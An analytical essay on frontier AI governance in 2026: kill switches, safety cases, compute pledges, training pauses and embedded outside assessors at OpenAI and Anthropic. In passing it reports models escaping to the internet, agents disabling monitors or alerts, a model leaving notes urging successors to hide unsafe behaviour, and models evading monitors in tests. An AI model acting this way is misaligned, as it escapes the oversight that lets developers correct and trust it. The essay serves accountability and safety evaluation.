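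Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, makes a deeper objection to relying on past incidents. He thinks a company can learn from incidents if it uses them to find the underlying problem, but that a company that keeps patching the latest symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". OpenAI argues that it can use what it learns from using a model to build stronger tests and safeguards before more people get access. Both could be right about different incidents. If the July fixes also prevent kinds of misbehaviour that the engineers did not have in mind, they probably address more than the symptom.

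### Stopping a run quickly

Faster detection alone would not have fixed September's failure, which was a failure of response. On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that registers every job using a model in its research infrastructure and can cut the job off from the model. When staff or the monitoring system trigger a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests until it is working again, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026).

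All the experiments need output from a model, so OpenAI can stop a job by controlling that output, even if the experiment's code is faulty. The design doesn't rely on each research team to write its own stop button, because researchers change their experiments' code often and may make mistakes in it.

The 35 seconds start when a person or system orders the stop. In September, the alert and the delay after it took up to 2 hours and 45 minutes. Control Room would have cut that to less than 16 minutes if a monitor had ordered the stop as soon as it raised the alarm, but it would have saved little time if staff had first argued about the alert for two hours. The monitoring system can now order a stop by itself in severe cases, so the response time depends largely on which cases OpenAI counts as severe.

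OpenAI has published no independent test of Control Room. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company hasn't disclosed how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether staff trust the monitors enough to let the system stop an expensive training run. An unannounced drill would measure the whole response, from the first suspicious action to the last output.

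### What other industries expect of a safety case

British regulators formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety engineering, a safety case begins when developers start work on a system and continues until they retire it. The developer identifies the hazards (possible sources of harm) and estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be. It removes the hazards it can and reduces the risk from the others. A hazard log records what remains, and a named person or organisation, the risk owner, decides whether to accept it.

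British safety law also requires developers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". A developer can stop only when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to justify leaving its monitors off during the July test. That would be hard, because OpenAI later estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs, and it has been willing to pay that since August.

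OpenAI's guidelines match some of these expectations. Senior managers with vetoes and personal responsibility are similar to risk owners, and the rule about tracing a misaligned model's output reflects the fact that a fault in one stage can cause harm in another. The main difference is that the guidelines start the safety case at RL training, while Feakins and colleagues would include pre-training, where a developer might remove material about biological weapons from the data. They criticise other researchers for proposing a separate safety case for pre-training, because the stages affect one another.

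A single safety case for a model's whole life would be harder to write, and OpenAI has a good argument for dividing the work. Staff can't describe the risks of public release in detail before they know what the trained model can do. But they could keep one document and add to it at each stage, so that the people approving internal use would see which worries the training team had left unresolved.

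Feakins and colleagues also warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic document that confirms what the company already wanted to do. OpenAI's November rule carries a real risk of this. If every research job with an agent needs an approved safety case, staff may reuse the same text for many jobs and hardly read it. A low rejection rate could mean that researchers prepare their cases well or that reviewers approve everything, so outsiders would need to see some of the cases reviewers sent back to tell which.

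Feakins and colleagues acknowledge several limits to the comparison with older industries. Developers have no agreed list of the hazards of advanced AI and few industry standards. Some mathematical methods from safety engineering will probably work poorly on such complicated and unpredictable systems. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that writing safety cases harms developers' thinking and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. That is true of good safety cases, but Greenblatt's worry is reasonable for a company that writes its safety case only at the end.

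Buhl and colleagues partly anticipated the academic criticism in 2024, when they proposed that developers use safety cases to justify developing a system as well as deploying it, and defined development to include training. OpenAI therefore had a published proposal for this kind of document to draw on almost two years before it issued its own guidelines.

### A finished safety case before each large run

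OpenAI now accepts the principle behind the first demand, that it should finish a safety case before each large training run begins. But its guidelines refer to documentation before "continuing" a run, which could allow staff to begin the run before documenting it. The safety case should name the hazards, the parts of the run that monitors will cover, the test results that would stop it, and the people who can order a stop. Staff will have to revise it as they learn more, but they should keep the original so that a reviewer can see whether they loosened a limit after the model crossed it.

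OpenAI could use its existing records to show that it meets this demand. Control Room registers each job, and the company requires an approved safety case for jobs with agents. An assessor could compare the date of each approval with the date the job started. METR would be well placed to do this because it plans to examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run. If every approval came before the job started and reviewers had sometimes refused approval, the charge of paper safety would be much weaker.

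The second demand is a public summary of each safety case. It could leave out anything that would help an attacker or a competitor and still give:

- the date of approval and the roles of the people who approved it
- the share of activity that the monitors covered
- the share of new, staged escapes they caught, with the false-alarm rate
- the longest time between an alert and the end of a run in practice
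- the main risks that remained, and the reasons for accepting them

Several of these figures would embarrass a company if they were bad, but none would help anyone repeat an escape. A company might reasonably wait until the run was over before publishing them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide capability limits does not specify how anyone would enforce them. Summaries in a common format would at least give an enforcer some information to work from.

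The third demand is an independent investigation of every serious incident. OpenAI brought in outside evaluators after the Hugging Face break-in, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a company that chooses which incidents outsiders investigate can leave out the ones that make it look worst. In aviation, official investigators examine serious accidents whether or not the airline wants them to.

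A fixed rule needs a definition of "serious", especially since California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents involving a loss of control. The definition could cover any case where a model gains unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, reaches the internet from an environment meant to be isolated, or disables a safeguard. It shouldn't depend on the damage done, because the September escape seems to have done little damage but revealed a fault in the response that could matter a great deal next time.

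Investigators would need the original records, which the storage proposed in OpenAI's guidelines would protect. They should be free to publish their conclusions, with redactions only for security or trade secrets, and to return later to test the fixes. OpenAI could afford this, though a small company might struggle to. To limit the cost, OpenAI could ask for a short inquiry into minor cases and a full one only if the short one found something new.

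## Whether companies will spend the time and computing power their plans need

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both plan to use AI systems to help align later ones. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, expects the companies to assign too few systems to this work when they could use them to build stronger models instead. A company could then fail even with an excellent method for checking AI-made alignment research.

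Dickens points out that AI companies already employ many capable researchers but put only a small share of them on alignment. He argues that if it will make sense to put most human-level AI systems on alignment, it should make sense to put most human researchers on it now. Since the companies don't, he expects them to divide AI labour the same way. He also expects the leading company's closest rival to be only a few months behind when human-level AI arrives. He predicts that the leader will then say it can't spare the time, and it can give the same reason at every later stage.

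A company might reply that today's models aren't dangerous enough to justify such a shift, and that its priorities will change when they are. Dickens would believe this more readily if the companies were already putting safety first. But today's split may be more innocent, since good alignment researchers are scarce. A company that can't hire enough of them might still run thousands of AIs to do the research.

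One reader replied to Dickens that a small share for alignment might be enough. If a company spends 5 per cent of its research effort on alignment and AI multiplies the whole effort by ten, alignment research also grows tenfold. It could grow more than capabilities research if capabilities research runs short of computing power first. Dickens therefore has to show both that the share will stay small and that a small share would be too little, and the companies' record can test only the first claim.

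### Twenty per cent of what?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later it disbanded the team, which had about 25 people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, reported that six people familiar with the team's work said OpenAI never came close to providing the promised amount. Managers also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

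Jan Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* says he claimed that OpenAI had not kept its commitment, which goes a little further than the words Kahn quotes.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The source's three possible readings would give the team very different amounts:

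| Reading of the pledge | Units in the first year | Units over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent every year | 20 | 80 |
| 5 per cent every year | 5 | 20 |
| A little at first, most of it in the fourth year | 1 or 2 | 20 |

A team that got two units in its first year would have received a tenth of what it was owed under the first reading and all of it under the third. Under the third reading, nobody could prove a breach until 2027.

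The pledge was also a share of a fixed amount. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, the company could keep its pledge on the second reading even as the five units for alignment fell from 5 per cent of the total in the first year to less than 0.2 per cent in the fourth.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20 per cent, but for "safety measures" in general. That could include filters against misuse, which do nothing to align a superintelligence. The episode is good evidence for Dickens's view, because OpenAI had described the team's problem as critical to humanity's future and still turned down the team's requests. However, the evidence covers only one company and comes mostly from anonymous sources. OpenAI may behave differently now, but it has not published the figure that would show whether it does.

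### What Anthropic's figures cover

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, gives a figure for how the company divides its computing power. It also covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its agents.

Headlines reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic worked out the figure from internal records such as Slack messages. The index measures who does the work but not its purpose, so the figure could still be 26 per cent if Claude led only capabilities research or only alignment research.

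The computing figures are more useful here. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research computing, according to Mint. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12 per cent. If AI-driven research took up a quarter of the total, for example, the safety share of everything else would have been:

(0.06 − 0.25 × 0.12) ÷ 0.75 = 4 per cent

In that week, then, safety work made up a larger share of Anthropic's AI-driven research than of its other research, measured by computing power. This is some evidence against Dickens, who expects companies to divide AI labour as they divide human labour. But 88 per cent of the computing power for AI-driven research went to other work, and one week of data can't show whether safety's share is rising or falling.

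Anthropic calls its figures conservative. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* explains that when work advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work. What counts as safety is less clear. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same 6 to 12 per cent as going towards "safety monitoring". If the figure includes monitoring, the share for alignment research is smaller.

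The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the 26 per cent and Anthropic's heavy spending on speeding up AI research among reasons to doubt the company's commitment to safety. According to Zvi's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to slow down. That is a fair defence against a charge of hypocrisy, but it also supports Dickens's description of what companies ordinarily do with AI researchers.

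### The promise Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if the company's scaling outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Semafor describes this as a binary trigger.

Version 3.0 removed the trigger. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, a pause now depends on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, and Anthropic argues in the policy that one developer pausing while others moved ahead without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe". The new wording therefore also considers what other companies are doing, where the old wording only compared Anthropic's models with its own safeguards.

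Anthropic openly cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons, Firstpost reports. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". These reasons reflect the competitive pressure Dickens describes, which Anthropic had promised more explicitly than any other company to resist.

GovAI at first reacted badly to the change, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. GovAI became more positive after a closer look, partly because the new policy requires more disclosure. The policy also commits Anthropic to matching a competitor's protections if they work better and cost about the same. Zvi thinks that breaking a commitment openly shows more integrity than breaking it silently later, or quietly rewriting the policy just before a release.

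Both points are reasonable, but neither helps people who had relied on the promise. One critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him that the policy was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to, unlike its vaguer statements about not advancing AI capabilities. Anthropic can still pause, but it no longer has to explain a decision not to.

### The pauses of 2026

If competition always won, companies would never stop. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic did, at least in part.

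| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved before its planned October release |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, disclosed on 31 August |

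According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI paused some of its development because of safety concerns for the first time after the break-in at Hugging Face. The company said stronger security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

OpenAI also slowed work on Astra because its Preparedness Framework required it to, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A written promise had delayed a company's work less than six months after Anthropic decided that such promises made little sense.

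The September pause followed a research model's escape onto the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the upgrades made after July had been insufficient. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that before resuming, it had to confirm it had closed the gap and then attack the system again itself. OpenAI also gave up training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised what the model did. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) reports that work resumed after 11 days, once OpenAI had finished the investigation and upgrades.

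Of these decisions, OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra counts most against Dickens. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of this alignment failure. The commercial loss may have been modest, since the company had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

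OpenAI also uses computing power for safety monitoring in its daily operations. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference computing it covers, and that OpenAI won't bill customers for the increase. This figure is easy to confuse with the 2023 pledge. If the monitored activity took up 30 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring it would need the equivalent of another 6 per cent of the total, and none of that would go to alignment research.

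Anthropic was slower to accept that it needed to stop anything. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. According to Mathur, it has since delayed its next model to January and moved 100 staff to safety work. Moving the staff answers Dickens more directly than any of the pauses, because it changes who works on what.

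OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. Both followed security failures, and the company used much of the time to repair sandboxes and monitoring. Dickens asks whether a company will take the harder step of holding back a model that seems to work, perhaps for months, so that AI systems can study how to align the next one. No company has yet had to make that choice.

### Where the spare computing power went

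New security rules restricted work on Astra on 7 August. In the following week, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the number of GPUs (the chips used for AI) assigned to RL work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

OpenAI gives only percentages, but they are enough to reconstruct the proportions. If Astra-class work had 100 GPUs before the restriction, it lost about 59. Other models gained about 50, so they must have had roughly 293 to begin with:

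| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
| Other models | 293 | 343 |
| Total | 393 | 384 |

Total use of computing power in this kind of work fell by only about 2 per cent, as researchers found other things to do with it. OpenAI says that computing power stays valuable when new controls arrive and "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

This doesn't prove that the GPUs went to capabilities research. Some of the work on other models may have been about alignment, and OpenAI said in August that it was moving safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the GPUs for Astra-class experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. But a company can slow one model without spending more on alignment, and outsiders have evidence mainly about the slowdown. OpenAI deserves credit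 for publishing figures that make its pause look less impressive.

### The case against stopping alone

Suppose a careful company and a careless one are equally advanced. If only the careful one stops for six months, the careless one will have the most capable model in the world, and the careful one will have less influence over what happens next. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

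Amodei also gives a more hopeful reason to stay in front. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible development is possible and so puts pressure on its rivals to copy it. In his experience, this works much better when the company is at the frontier. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyber misuse. He thinks that by waiting, Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

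That example also shows that a company can give up several months and remain one of the leaders. The argument against stopping alone is much weaker against a short pause than against a long one with no end date, because a company with a three-month lead could stop for two months and still be ahead. A lead helps safety only if the company eventually uses it, and Dickens is right that the company never will if it treats every rival's progress as a reason to wait.

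A company can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed three steps to deal with this: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. The other two steps need rivals or governments to agree. According to Ghaffary, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules. Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own.

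AI company employees and other safety experts had also applied pressure through a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It appeared before OpenAI announced its first pause, which OpenAI described as "pacing model development". Axios says that all the frontier companies had signed the letter together, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. An employee's signature doesn't commit an employer to anything, and a company can call almost any speed "pacing" until somebody defines the word. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has also asked for a way to pause AI development worldwide.

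Anthropic expects its published measurements to shift if the industry coordinates on pace, which gives outsiders one way to check the competition argument. If companies reached such an agreement and the share of computing power used for safety stayed at 6 per cent, competition could not have been the main reason it was low.

### An audited share that holds

Dickens would be wrong about a company if an auditor confirmed that it was spending a substantial share of its computing power and AI labour on alignment, and that the share didn't fall as its models improved. A steady 6 per cent would show only that competition hadn't reduced the share further. This wouldn't refute him, because he already expects a small minority of AI systems to work on safety. The company should therefore say in advance what share its plan needs, and why. If it argued that 10 per cent was enough, for example, critics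 could dispute its reasoning and check its spending against that figure.

AI labour needs its own figure because a company's staff numbers can hide a change. OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Imagine 100 researchers, ten of them on alignment, with 310 agent-workdays of help each day. If only 3 per cent of the agents' work was on alignment, the share of all labour would be:

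(10 + 9.3) ÷ 410 = 4.7 per cent

The company could truthfully say that a tenth of its researchers worked on alignment, although the real share of effort had halved.

OpenAI could produce this figure without much difficulty. It has already sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. It could sort the same records by purpose to show how much of the work was for alignment.

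### A yearly figure, a stopping rule and fair warning

The first demand is a yearly figure, under a definition that stays the same. The definition matters because one budget can support very different claims, as this invented example of 100 units of research computing power shows:

| Use of computing power | Units | Safety share if the company counts this and everything above it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 4 | 4% |
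| Safeguards against misuse | 3 | 7% |
| Monitoring the company's own agents | 8 | 15% |
| Work that helps safety and capabilities equally | 15 | 30% |
| Other capabilities research | 70 | Not counted |

Companies should publish each line separately, for the whole year. If they change the definition, they should recalculate the previous year's figure under the new one. Publishing percentages would reveal little about how much computing power a company has. Anthropic already plans to have outside evaluators monitor its measurements, so it could meet most of this demand by measuring a whole year instead of a sample week and separating alignment research from the rest.

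Second, outsiders can demand that companies state the conditions under which they will stop. OpenAI promises to "respond appropriately", including by slowing or stopping, whenever it finds that going ahead would pose an unacceptable safety risk. Outsiders can't tell when OpenAI is obliged to act on that promise. A better promise would name the test results or incidents that trigger a pause, the work that must stop, and the evidence needed to restart it. OpenAI's conditions for resuming in September were close to this standard, but it wrote them after the escape. Given what happened to the GPUs in August, the promise should also specify where the freed computing power may go. A company that believes it can't stop alone could make its promise depend on its rivals, provided it named them and specified how large a lead it would need.

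The third demand is that companies give public notice, with reasons, before they weaken a commitment. Anthropic does part of this well. Its policy page lists earlier versions with the changes marked, and it explained its reasons when it released version 3.0. But the new version took effect on the day it was announced, so employees, customers and governments could object only afterwards. Sixty days' notice, for instance, would have given them time to respond.

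A notice period should apply only when a company loosens its rules, so that it doesn't delay improvements. A company that found a dangerous fault in a rule could change it at once and publish the reason. But companies rarely describe a change as a weakening. In April, Anthropic made what it called a clarification to its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which set the threshold higher than one natural reading of the old text. The notice period should therefore cover any edit that would let the company do something the old wording could reasonably be read to forbid, whatever the company calls the edit.

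## Outside assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same, giving outsiders "employee-like access". An embedded assessor is an outsider who works inside a company in this way and can see its non-public systems and records.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testers want this. Until recently, outsiders often received a model only once it was finished, shortly before release. The break-in at Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can check those procedures by questioning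 the model.

Embedded assessors make OpenAI's safety claims more credible only if the company's limits on their access don't hide the faults they are there to find. It would have been much easier to believe that the limits hide no such faults if OpenAI had given the assessors access like an employee's.

### The four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies scheming; Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates models; and Goodfire, a company that researches what happens inside models. Zvi quotes most of the terms, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives Transluce's own terms in detail.

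| Assessor | Question | Access | Length | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would the safeguards detect it? | Selected models, training data and records, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Four months, with six people | Two reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest RL run produce misaligned behaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | Saved copies of the model, with training, test and monitoring records from that run | Not announced | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
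| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety-case documents | Six weeks from early December | Its own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What does activity inside a model reveal during training? | "Deep access" to models and systems, not defined further | Not announced | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

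METR can set its own priorities, but only within one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this arrangement was "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. The two have provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitors but not on what it will cover.

Goodfire's role is closer to a supplier's, and Zvi compares it to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well help OpenAI's researchers fix faults, but the public will have to rely mainly on the other three for independent evidence.

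OpenAI says the assessments also support a different promise, made in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed this voluntary agreement on 29 September. According to ITPro, OpenAI says it agreed there "to independent assessments of our safety controls". Zvi finds it plausible that the November agreements meet that commitment, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge. A company could satisfy the accord by letting outsiders check a few selected controls, which is far less than employee-like access.

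### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will look for subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions, for example by weakening a monitor or tampering with its successor. Apollo's agreement divides the question into four claims, and evidence could contradict each of them.

| Claim | Evidence that would show it is false |
|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training records in which subversive attempts earned more reward than honest attempts at the same task |
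| Strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate efforts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion | A repeatable test in which a model undermines its overseers |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | A record of real work in which a model did so |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A known case of subversion in which monitors read the model's reasoning and found nothing wrong |

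For the claim about training, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will see results from RL runs, including rewards and any available reasoning. Suppose a model attempts one coding task 1,000 times. In 50 attempts it switches off a program that monitors it, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.9, while the rest average 0.6. Training would then tend to make the model switch off the program more often, even if the engineers didn't intend that. Apollo could check for this by testing copies of the model saved at different points in the run.

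OpenAI has already found something similar. According to UA.News, GPT-5.6 Sol started writing notes during training that told later versions to conceal mistakes and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo would need to find out whether the rewards encouraged this.

The claim about evaluations depends on what "strong" means. OpenAI could dismiss a test that provoked subversion as unrealistic, or call a weak test strong because the model passed it. Apollo should therefore decide beforehand which tests count as strong. It should also say whether these include tests that order a model to evade its monitors, since Astra has already done so in some of OpenAI's tests.

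The claim about internal use may already be false, because agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring or turned off alerts during coding tasks. That was subversion if they did it to escape oversight, but the claim might still be true if they were only removing something that blocked their work. Apollo needs a rule for telling these cases apart, such as whether the model mentioned the monitor in its reasoning or hid the change afterwards.

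It also matters how much of the internal use Apollo can examine. Suppose models attempted subversion on five unrelated occasions, and Apollo had the records of a random tenth of their work. The chance that those records would include at least one attempt is:

1 − 0.9^5 = 41 per cent

With 60 per cent of the records, the chance would be 99 per cent, so a clean result would mean much more.

To test the claim about detectable reasoning, Apollo needs cases where it knows from changed files or network logs that subversion occurred. It can then measure how often monitors that read the reasoning raise an alarm. The claim should specify a minimum detection rate, because a monitor that catches only one attempt in three would be a poor safeguard. If this claim fails, the absence of alarms during internal use also becomes weak evidence that no subversion occurred.

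Apollo may not have enough access to support any of the claims in general. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo could still find a fault in that part, but finding none would reveal little about other models or internal use. This account rests on one short news report, and Apollo's own publications should show whether it is accurate.

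### What the assessors can't do

Transluce says its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages.

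Apollo can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An engineer who thought a manager had ignored an alert would have to let the company know before explaining the problem to an assessor, which will discourage the people an investigator most needs to hear from.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule sensibly protects against rumours, but it gives OpenAI a lot of control when OpenAI also decides which records Apollo can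 see.

The larger omission, Zvi points out, is that none of the four agreements has an assessor check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For instance, an assessor could use the company's records to see whether staff now stop a runaway training job faster than they did in September, but none of the announced questions covers this. Transluce will see safety-case documents, but only to help it judge how good the alignment tests are.

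Short visits also cause problems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers had six days on site in total for the earlier investigation of the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the researchers themselves acknowledged that relying on AI agents was a limitation.

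Three safety researchers OpenAI recently dismissed also object to the new terms. According to Zvi, they were closely involved with the Hugging Face investigation, and all three think the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for two of the outside investigators, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly. Mikita Balesni says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer.

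These researchers saw how OpenAI dealt with outsiders, though they may resent the company for firing them. Transluce's statement supports their main point about access. Zvi adds that OpenAI ostensibly fired them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the firings were justified, employees who remember them may tell the new assessors less.

### Secrets and missing standards

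OpenAI has reason to be careful. CNA reports that AI companies fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The problem is especially clear with METR, which now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher who had seen how one company trains its models could help the other without copying any files.

Some precautions guard against leaks without limiting what assessors can investigate. In a pilot last summer, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research had an escort and used devices that never left OpenAI's premises. OpenAI's November protocols include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods. The company may still need to withhold a few valuable details of a model's design. But fear of leaks doesn't justify preventing an employee from telling an assessor about a safety problem, because the assessor already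 has a duty to keep secrets.

OpenAI also says it is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. In a statement to NPR, whose report Boise State Public Radio carried, it said that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects these relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. This would be a fair defence if Altman had promised only a first attempt, but his words set a standard that most people can understand without industry guidelines.

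Assessors also had more to build on than this reply suggests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework from AVERI, an AI auditing institute whose founder previously led policy research at OpenAI. The framework has 47 co-authors and defines four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. Staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce contributed to it. Transluce will also report its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard for evaluators. In May, OpenAI published its own recommendations in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). None of these settles every question about embedded work. By November, OpenAI could also have copied a competitor.

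### How Anthropic has kept its pledge

By mid-October, Anthropic had agreed to give six METR researchers employee-level access. They received work laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly comparable to those of the company's risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks.

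Anthropic also gave up the right to block METR's assessments. It can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can describe what it removed and say whether it agrees with the reason.

Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, which provide a rough scale for judging OpenAI's pilot. In the lowest tier, evaluators do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. The highest tier adds access close to an employee's, and so far only METR has it.

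Apollo and Transluce would belong roughly in the middle tier. Both control their own conclusions, though OpenAI can redact the evidence. But Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it has less freedom there than an evaluator in Anthropic's lowest tier, who can ask for permission. In the highest tier, assessors could follow leads that nobody had anticipated when they signed the agreement. For example, they could read about a failed test in an internal message, ask the engineer what happened, and look up the records the same afternoon.

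Deep access doesn't guarantee that assessors can publish what they find. In last summer's pilot, METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's internal code and gave the company a 61-page report, but they agreed to publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose the redactions. Anthropic also made extensive redactions to METR's November report on AI research at the company.

Another weakness of Anthropic's program is the small number of assessors. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says the security practitioner Jacob Krell in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a small team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and warns that it will leave something unreviewed. Apollo is also sending six people to OpenAI, and for only four months.

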